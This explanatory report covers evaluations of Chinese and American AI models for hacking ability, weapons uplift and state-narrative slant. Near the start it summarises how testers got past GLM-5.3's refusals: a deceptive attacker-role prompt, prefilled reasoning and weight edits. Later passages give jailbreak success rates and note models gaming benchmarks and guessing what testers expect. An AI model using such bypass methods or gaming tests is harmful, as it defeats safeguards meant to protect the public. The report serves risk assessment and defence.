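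Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to block any attempt at exploit-building or network attacks in the joint test. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which replaced it at the top of the open-weight rankings, refuses many openly harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past those refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that a deceptive prompt casting the model as an autonomous attacker worked 64% of the time, and writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. Anthropic also altered the weights to suppress refusals, after which GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of requests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on, though outsiders can't alter those models' weights.

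A high refusal rate on a list of malicious questions is poor evidence that a model is hard to misuse, because an attacker can split an attack into technical tasks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for about two weeks for further safety work. According to Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further training. That training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for the new model, more than double GLM-5.2's.

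The developer's figures also show that two models can look equal on a test of one skill and differ widely on a test of another. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen at Reuters. On ExploitBench, which tests using the flaws, Mythos 5 was far ahead with 78.0%.

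Government testers broadly confirmed the improvement. In September, NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, though some months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

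In Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 also came close to an American rival at building exploits. In 410 attempts with each model on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments in April, did so 56 times (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). These rates, 12% and 14%, are far below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on the same benchmark, probably because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while a score based on flags also gives credit for partial ones.

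On a harder internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank them. The comparison with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is more informative, because none of those three gained full control in any task.

Anthropic also had researchers work alongside the model, as an attacker with some expertise might. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. The second exploit took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, chose these two cases,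 and they don't show how often such sessions fail. But they suggest that testing a model alone may miss much of what it can do for a skilled person.

The testing company Irregular found a much wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading American models. It ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which an attack has to pass through several dependent stages. The model completed three scenarios at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, opened alternative routes through the network and coordinated its work across several machines.

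Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes that leading closed-weight models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios (GPT-6 Astra) and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the exact ratio means little, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Anthropic's near-tie and Irregular's wide gap are compatible. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April on exploiting a flaw in one program, while Irregular compared it with newer models on attacks that involve a long chain of decisions. GLM-5.2 was similarly uneven, doing best on the shortest tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

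Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws planted in open-source code. The model used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, so at least some of those successes may overstate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software.

### Why some tests put Chinese models ahead

On 23 November 2026 an Israeli company, A Security, published results that seem to contradict all this. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, matched or beat the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI that it compared them with. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek's model found 93% of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once in three runs.

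The task was narrower than Irregular's or UK AISI's. A Security generated web applications with 14 planted flaws each, behind realistic defences such as a firewall and limits on the number of requests. Its system of four agents then used each model to work through the same 100 leads. Each model only had to carry out a long series of short investigations, which even a fairly small model can do well. It didn't have to search a whole network or plan an attack lasting many hours, because the system had done much of that work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led this test but was among the models that scored zero on Anthropic's hardest exploit tasks.

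In an application with 14 flaws, the difference between 86% and 93% is one flaw. The comparison did not include Anthropic's models. A Security may also have tuned its agents in ways that happen to suit some models better than others.

Tooling also affected results in a test of GLM-5.2 by Semgrep, a US company that makes code-checking software, described in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The task was to detect a common web flaw that lets users see other people's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% or 28%, depending on how Semgrep configured it, and Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. The software around the model therefore mattered more than whether the model was Chinese or American.

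A Security's results are still useful to defenders, because many real intrusions begin with an ordinary flaw in a web application. They also show that DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 and the closed-weight models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures leave out part of the system's running costs, and A Security calculated GLM-5.3's cost from list prices and the others' from its own spending. Even so, DeepSeek's cost advantage is more than tenfold, and an attacker who wants to probe thousands of websites may prefer a cheap, adequate model to a more capable one.

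### UK AISI's hardest range

The most capable American models improved again in the autumn. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

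Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack path planted by its designers. The company's office, management and research systems are in separate domains, and internal traffic is encrypted or signed. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on each machine looks for attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agent starts on an attacker's machine that is connected to the network but has no login details. It has to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research domain.

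OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) says that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

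These three models are far more capable than Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts on a much weaker network. But all three are American, so the Zero Energy results don't show how far GLM-5.3 would get. Its performance on ExploitBench is a poor basis for guessing, because exploiting a flaw in one program is a much narrower task than taking over a network.

### From a simulated network to a real one

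These ranges all differ from real company networks. Some of the differences make a model look more dangerous than it would be outside the laboratory, and others make it look less dangerous.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People defending the network | None | None | Overstates the danger |
| Automated defences | None | Security software on each machine | Their absence overstates the danger |
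| Consequences of setting off an alert | None | No team to respond | Overstates the danger |
| Starting position | Inside the network | No login details, but more internal access than intended | Overstates the ability to break in from outside |
| Route to the goal | Planted on purpose | None planted | A planted route mostly overstates the danger |
| Help from a human attacker | None | None | Understates the danger |

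The lack of defenders is probably the most serious problem. An agent on The Last Ones can scan every machine and guess passwords noisily without being stopped. In a company with a competent security team, the same behaviour could end the attack at step 3. How much this inflates the results depends on whether a model could work quietly if it had to, and there is some evidence that this skill lags behind the others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of short network-attack tasks but only 52% of tasks that involved evading detection. Its predecessor, though much weaker overall, had managed 51% on the evasion tasks.

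If a cyber range has no penalty for being detected, an agent that triggers many alerts may lack the skill to avoid them, or it may have taken the fastest route to its goal because it had no reason to be careful. The test can't show which. A fairer test would end the run or isolate a machine once the agent triggered enough alerts. UK AISI is working on adding active defences to its ranges.

Starting a test inside the network skips what may be the hardest part of a real attack, which is getting in. How much this distorts the result depends on the attacker. A range that begins inside is quite realistic for a criminal group that buys stolen passwords or an intelligence service with an insider, because they already have a way in. An amateur with only a laptop and a downloaded model would have to break in first.

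Zero Energy was supposed to be stricter on this point, but a router fault let the models pass off their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into any of the company's outward-facing machines. UK AISI plans to correct this and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Until then, the result is good evidence of what these models can do after a break-in, but weak evidence that they could break in.

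A test network with a planted attack path can overstate a model's ability, because a well-run real network may have no such path. Sometimes a test can understate it instead. The Last Ones is a chain of 32 steps, so a model that fails at one may be stuck, whereas a neglected company network might offer several other routes. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows that they don't need a prepared route. There is no comparable evidence for any Chinese model.

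UK AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections in Zero Energy, including one that guards stored passwords, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The software also lacked the latest security updates. Both made the attack easier than it would be on a fully protected network, although many real companies are even slower to update. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security, which could make their networks harder or easier to attack.

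Biases that understate a model's abilities are easier to overlook. UK AISI uses simple scaffolds and doesn't let a person step in when the agent is stuck. It expects that better software, larger budgets or human guidance would each improve the results, and a state agency would have all three. Human help might matter most for a model like GLM-5.2, which stalls partway through an attack that an experienced operator could help it continue.

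These biases don't cancel out neatly, and no published test measures their combined effect. NIST is therefore cautious about Kimi K3. It concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The NCSC is similarly cautious about the Astra models. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

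## Testing for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Assessors can watch whether an AI agent breaks into a simulated network, but they cannot responsibly test weapons assistance in the same way, because the last step would be to make the weapon. They instead test separate steps between a model's answer and a working weapon, and have to infer the rest.

### The chain from answer to weapon

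To conclude that a model would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, an assessor has to establish five things.

| What has to be true | How testers can check it | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | Ask it sensitive questions and count the refusals | The answer may be vague |
| The answer is detailed | Compare it with a list of points that a full answer would cover | The details may be wrong |
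| The answer is correct | Use questions that experts have written and answered | The user may be unable to carry it out |
| A person does better with the model | Give the model to one group but not another, and compare their work | The task may not be what holds back a real programme |
| The gain matters to a real programme | Compare it with the programme's staff, materials and equipment | The programme may still fail for other reasons |

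Tests further down the table take longer and cost more. A computer can run and mark a refusal test, while a trial with people in a laboratory takes months. CAISI's published biology test of GLM-5.2 covers only the first two rows.

### Refusals and detail

For that test, CAISI used a private set of sensitive biology questions. A second model graded the responses and counted only those that complied fully with the request. To measure detail, CAISI used a separate marking guide for each question and calculated the share of relevant keywords each response contained. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models, with or without a jailbreak, and gave more detail. It complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

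Comparing GLM-5.2 with the other Chinese models gives better evidence of how Z.ai trained it than comparing it with the American models, because CAISI ran all the Chinese models without added filters. The American models ran with filters on, which could account for much of the gap between them and GLM-5.2.

Counting keywords shows only whether an answer mentions the right things. A bread recipe with badly wrong proportions could get full marks if it mentioned flour, water, yeast and salt. CAISI acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't measure accuracy, so the additional detail in GLM-5.2's answers might help an attacker or waste months of their time.

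Vaccine researchers and doctors also ask about dangerous pathogens, so answering a sensitive question isn't always a fault. A model that answers more of these questions may have weaker safeguards against attackers, or it may turn away fewer legitimate scientists, and the compliance rate alone can't show which.

In earlier tests, some Chinese models refused very few dangerous chemistry questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of a set of explicitly dangerous chemistry questions, and that two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused 1.3% and 2.4%. On another set of chemistry questions, two other Qwen models refused about a third. Both the models and the questions differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of questions mattered, but it is a reason not to compare refusal rates from different tests. These models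 are also much older than the ones CAISI tested in 2026.

Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, tries to get past the models' safeguards instead of just counting refusals. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on private benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

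Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. A company that hosts its own model can notice someone making 50 such attempts and close the account, so the same rate offers less protection when the model is open-weight.

### Accuracy

CAISI's general science tests give a rough idea of how accurate GLM-5.2's biology answers might be. On GPQA-Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology and chemistry, the model scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On science olympiad problems, it scored 74.5%, while the three American models scored 79% to 83%. GLM-5.2 is therefore unlikely to be far less accurate than the American models on sensitive questions, unless Z.ai kept dangerous material out of its training data.

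Some question sets are more closely related to weapons. WMDP-Chemistry tests knowledge that its designers chose as a proxy for knowledge about chemical weapons, so that they could publish the questions without revealing anything too dangerous. Human experts scored 43.3%, and according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, all the leading models tested in 2025 scored significantly higher. These results are fairly strong evidence that the models had broad knowledge, but weaker evidence that they could replace a chemist, who can look up forgotten facts and knows how to work in a laboratory.

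DualChem, the benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government, addresses a different weakness in earlier tests, most of which used openly harmful requests. Its questions are ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a good or a bad material. Other questions cover molecular design and information management. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that government specialists helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to categorise the questions.

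Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop gives results only for the whole group, so they don't show how Chinese models compare with American ones.

The results on risk awareness may be more important. The models' assessments of how harmful a question could be often differed from experts'. Even when a model identified both harmful and legitimate uses for a question, it usually answered. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't. A refusal test that contains only openly malicious requests won't detect this problem, just as it wouldn't have detected that GLM-5.2 would build exploits.

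An accuracy of 67% helps a novice much less than the figure suggests. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 67% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole procedure right about 2% of the time, compared with about 60% if its accuracy on each step were 95%. Real errors aren't independent, and people can correct some of them by trying again. But the calculation shows why an improvement on difficult questions can matter a great deal, and why an expert who can spot the wrong step gets more from the same model than a novice does.

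Average scores can hide this kind of improvement. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer provide any information about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. Suppose every model solves the easiest 80 tasks in a benchmark of 100. A model that also solves 15 of the remaining 20 scores 95%, while one that solves only 5 of them scores 85%. The scores differ by just 10 percentage points, but the first model solves three times as many of the difficult tasks.

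### Laboratory trials

To find out whether a model helps a person, testers have to watch people use it. An early pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave participants a complex procedure common in biological research. Some had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and others had only the internet. The study was too small to produce statistically significant results. It was mainly useful because watching participants helped the researchers identify points where controls might limit malicious use.

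*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

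The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories commonly use the virus in the trial to carry genes, and it isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

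The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out an effect from the models. Only nine did, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. They had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

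The secondary results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance.

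The models in this trial were chosen because they did well on biology benchmarks, but they still gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices often couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

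### Why the result may not last

The trial used models from 2025, none of them Chinese. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, almost four months after the trial ended. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is therefore probably more capable than the models the participants used. CAISI based its comparison on subjects such as mathematics and software, so GLM-5.2 would not necessarily be a better laboratory assistant, but the trial's null result can't be assumed to apply to it.

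Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, particularly if they can use specialised biology software. People are also getting more practice with AI. Participants who had models got further through the steps, so they might have completed more tasks in a longer trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to avoid attracting attention. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Even a large positive result would therefore not have settled the question in the last row of the table.

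Such trials are hard to keep current because new models come out so often. Two were released while this one was running, one of them four days before the end, and the results appeared six months later. By contrast, CAISI and UK AISI published cyber results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on randomised trials of this kind and found methodological problems at every stage. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and systems that track versions. An open-weight model avoids the problem of changing versions because the downloaded file stays the same.

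The US government is now drafting its own guidance on how to evaluate uplift. CAISI published a first draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence". NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

Any evaluator has to decide what the comparison group may use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for their comparison group, which isolates the effect of AI but is increasingly unlike ordinary life. For a new Chinese model, the best alternative may be another open-weight model already online. GLM-5.3 might add little for someone who already has GLM-5.2, even if either would add a lot for someone with only a textbook.

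The first comparison helps assessors judge whether one more release makes matters worse, and the second helps them judge how much protection society needs against the models already available. An assessor who used only the first could find a small, tolerable increase in risk with each release and miss a large increase over several years.

### Trained scientists and state programmes

Unlike undergraduates learning to grow cells, scientists in a government weapons programme already have the basic skills. A model would be more likely to help them plan experiments, compare designs, analyse data or find out why something had failed. This help might save them months, but a trial that counts how many novices finish a task can't measure that.

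Experts may also get more out of the same model because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer before acting on it. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ from recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. If they are right, a model that is nearly useless to a novice could still be valuable to a state.

A state's scientists can already consult experienced colleagues, specialised software and records of earlier work, so a model has to offer more before it makes a difference to them. A state may also be held back by something other than knowledge. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large industrial plants. A model couldn't supply the material, though it might save some engineering time.

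Testing GLM-5.2 for help with nuclear weapons is mostly useful for assessing what governments and groups other than the Chinese state could gain by downloading it. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and its weapons laboratories are unlikely to learn the basics from the model. Assessing what China's own specialists might gain would require testing a more capable model, possibly an unreleased one, connected to tools that outsiders don't have.

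A trial closer to the state's situation would recruit experienced scientists and give them harmless research problems of comparable difficulty. Each scientist could work on some problems with the model and some without, which would help separate the model's effect from large differences in skill. The trial would measure time and quality as well as success. Experienced scientists are scarce and expensive, so the groups would probably be small. A government that employs weapons scientists could test them on the real subject instead, but it would have to keep the results secret.

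### Classified tests

US law treats nearly all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government has declassified it. That makes it almost impossible to test models openly on nuclear weapons. Testers need an answer key to mark a model's answers, and that key would be classified. The questions could reveal which problems weapons designers find difficult. Even a score published on its own could help someone decide which model to trust for weapons work.

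The US government's public work concentrates on subjects other than nuclear weapons. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI's national security evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, has appendices on the same three subjects. The Energy Department and its laboratories hold the government's nuclear expertise.

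Biology is less clear-cut because most of the science is published and no equivalent law makes it secret from the start. But a well-chosen list of questions can be dangerous even if each answer is public, because it shows an attacker what to look for. CAISI describes its biology benchmark as private. Only people with security clearance can see a classified test, but CAISI could in principle show private questions to outside biologists who agreed to keep them confidential.

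An outsider who doubts CAISI's ExploitBench result for GLM-5.2 can download the model and run the benchmark. They can't do the same for the biology result because they don't have the questions. They also can't check whether those questions resemble the problems a weapons maker would face, or whether the grading model graded useful answers correctly. They may not even know that a classified test took place. When a result is reassuring, only people with access to the test can tell whether the model is harmless or the test was poor.

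Some of the rules for judging results are also secret. The US government has a framework for evaluating leading models before their release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy made a legal request to see it and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much help with weapons the government would consider too much.

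Governments could disclose more without publishing anything dangerous. They could report how many questions a test contained, who wrote them and how well human experts answered them. Two governments could also test the same model with separate sets of secret questions and publish whether their results agreed.

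## Testing for influence operations and state narratives

Political answers are harder to grade than advice about chemistry, which experts can usually agree is right or wrong. The phrase "disinformation potential" also covers two different properties. One is slant, or how often a model gives a government's version of events in answer to ordinary questions. The other is how useful the model would be to someone running a covert campaign, who needs fake identities, persuasive messages and quick replies.

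A model can score high on repeating state narratives and low on persuasiveness, or the reverse. CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones, including Anthropic's Opus 4, and found that the American models rarely repeated claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Yet a later version, Opus 4.6, persuaded people most effectively in a series of British experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who got past its safeguards could have it argue for Beijing or Moscow. A small Chinese model might repeat the claim that Taiwan is a province of China, but in English too clumsy to be persuasive.

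People who run influence campaigns can tell a neutral model what to argue, so they don't need a slanted one. Slant is mainly a risk for a government or company that adopts the model.

### CAISI's alignment score

To measure slant, CAISI asks a model politically sensitive questions in several languages. The DeepSeek evaluation used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. CAISI compares each answer with a list of CCP talking points and calculates the percentage of those points that the answer agrees with. An answer that agrees with one of four points would score 25%. The average over all the questions is the model's "CCP alignment score".

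TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. NIST said in its summary that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. That ratio fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, but its rate in English was only about double that of the American models.

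In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, this time in Spanish and Arabic as well as Chinese and English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* scores the model's alignment with state narratives at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and reports very little alignment in Spanish or Arabic.

Kimi K2 Thinking's measured slant in Chinese was twice that of DeepSeek V3.1, but NIST warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two tests. If the new questions covered subjects on which Chinese models nearly always follow the Party, an unchanged model's average would rise. CAISI ran DeepSeek R1-0528 on the expanded set, and it scored about the same in Chinese as Kimi K2 Thinking.

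NIST describes these results as a measure of censorship, but the score could miss refusals to answer, the simplest kind of censorship. A refusal doesn't agree with any talking points, so a model that refuses could look unbiased by NIST's definition. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, describes a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus that put 145 sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western ones.

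CAISI's 2026 assessments of Chinese models include no alignment score, so its public figures on slant all describe models from 2025.

### How the setting changes the answer

More recently, Vals AI, a US company that benchmarks models, put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to current models in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Chinese models didn't always follow the Party line. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the main areas of abuse. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. Their slant appeared mostly as agreement with official positions, so counting refusals would miss it.

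Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that it worked for a US company generally reduced its slant, as did running a Chinese model inside software for coding agents. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, which are easier to mark, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer the tester expected. An alignment score therefore applies only to the languages, format and software that the tester used.

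Slant can also enter routine work. In some of Ozerov's tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, and OpenAI's newest image model did this too. Someone asking for help with another subject might not notice them.

*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, distinguishes censorship (withholding an answer) from "guidance" (choosing what to tell people). The researchers tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found guidance in all ten. Their method was qualitative, so it can't show how often guidance occurs.

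They also found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance. Other evidence is more mixed. When researchers asked a DeepSeek model about Uyghur detention camps, it answered that there was no evidence they existed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a model distilled from it (trained on its outputs) answered that there was evidence the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. Ozerov found less slant in some altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen, but the original slant sometimes resurfaced. A government that plans to use an altered version therefore has to test that version.

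A model's nationality is not a reliable guide to whether it repeats state narratives, either. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more positively when users ask in Chinese. They link this to government control of the media, which affects the text that models learn from. Fortune (2026) notes that the findings don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's model.

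Russia may be deliberately trying to spread propaganda through other countries' chatbots. NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites, found in April 2026 that the chatbot of the French company Mistral repeated false claims in 50% of English tests and 56.6% of French ones. bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) reports that NewsGuard thinks the likely cause is a network of 370 websites. The network seems designed to fill search results and chatbot answers with Russian propaganda. A government that tested only its rivals' models would miss this risk.

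### Who decides what is false

Some of the claims in these tests are plainly factual. Taiwan has its own elected government, so a model that says Beijing currently governs the island is wrong. Whether Taiwan is a country is less clearly a factual question. Few governments recognise it as one, and the United States is not among them. Yet Lin and Sadeghi (2025) count "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*.

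If a tester's list has many claims of this second kind, the score partly measures political disagreement. Readers therefore need to see the talking points and know who wrote them to interpret an alignment score. Ozerov acknowledges this problem and defines a pro-China lean partly by whether an answer is positive about China's government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

CAISI asked American and Chinese models the same questions about China, but it has published no equivalent test of how often any model repeats misleading claims favoured by the US government. Its mandate to look for foreign influence explains this gap. A low score for an American model therefore shows that it seldom repeats Beijing's claims, but not whether it repeats Washington's. A more even test would use false claims from both governments and ask reviewers from other countries to check the facts.

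### Two intelligence services publish their tests

Intelligence services rarely publish their tests of foreign models, but Taiwan's National Security Bureau (NSB) did so in November 2025. It had worked with the Justice Ministry's investigators and the police to inspect five Chinese chatbot apps, DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao.

Taipei Times (2025) reports that the NSB judged the apps' security on 15 indicators from a government standard for mobile software. DeepSeek violated eight and Tongyi 11. The inspectors used ten further indicators, from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center, to judge what the apps wrote. They found that the apps tended to adopt Beijing's position on Taiwan and the South China Sea and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". The apps could also easily produce inflammatory material, defame people and spread rumours.

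The NSB listed these findings together, although the last is about usefulness to a propagandist and the others are about slant. Press accounts of the inspection include no scores for content. They also include no comparison with chatbots from other countries, so it is hard to tell whether the apps were unusually willing to write inflammatory material.

Testing the apps made sense for a public warning because most people use them rather than the weights. However, the results may not hold for a downloaded model. The China Media Project dealt with this by testing DeepSeek R1 in the app, on Hugging Face's servers and, in a smaller version, on its own computers. It found guidance in all three.

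Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) quotes the NSB's conclusion that the models' data systems are subject to the Chinese government's "political censorship and control". Chinese companies must follow rules on political content, but slanted answers alone aren't enough to tell whether the slant comes from those rules or from training data full of state media. Four days after the NSB's statement, a deputy minister said that all government agencies were barred from using Chinese AI apps, according to the Taipei Times. Previously, the government had banned only DeepSeek.

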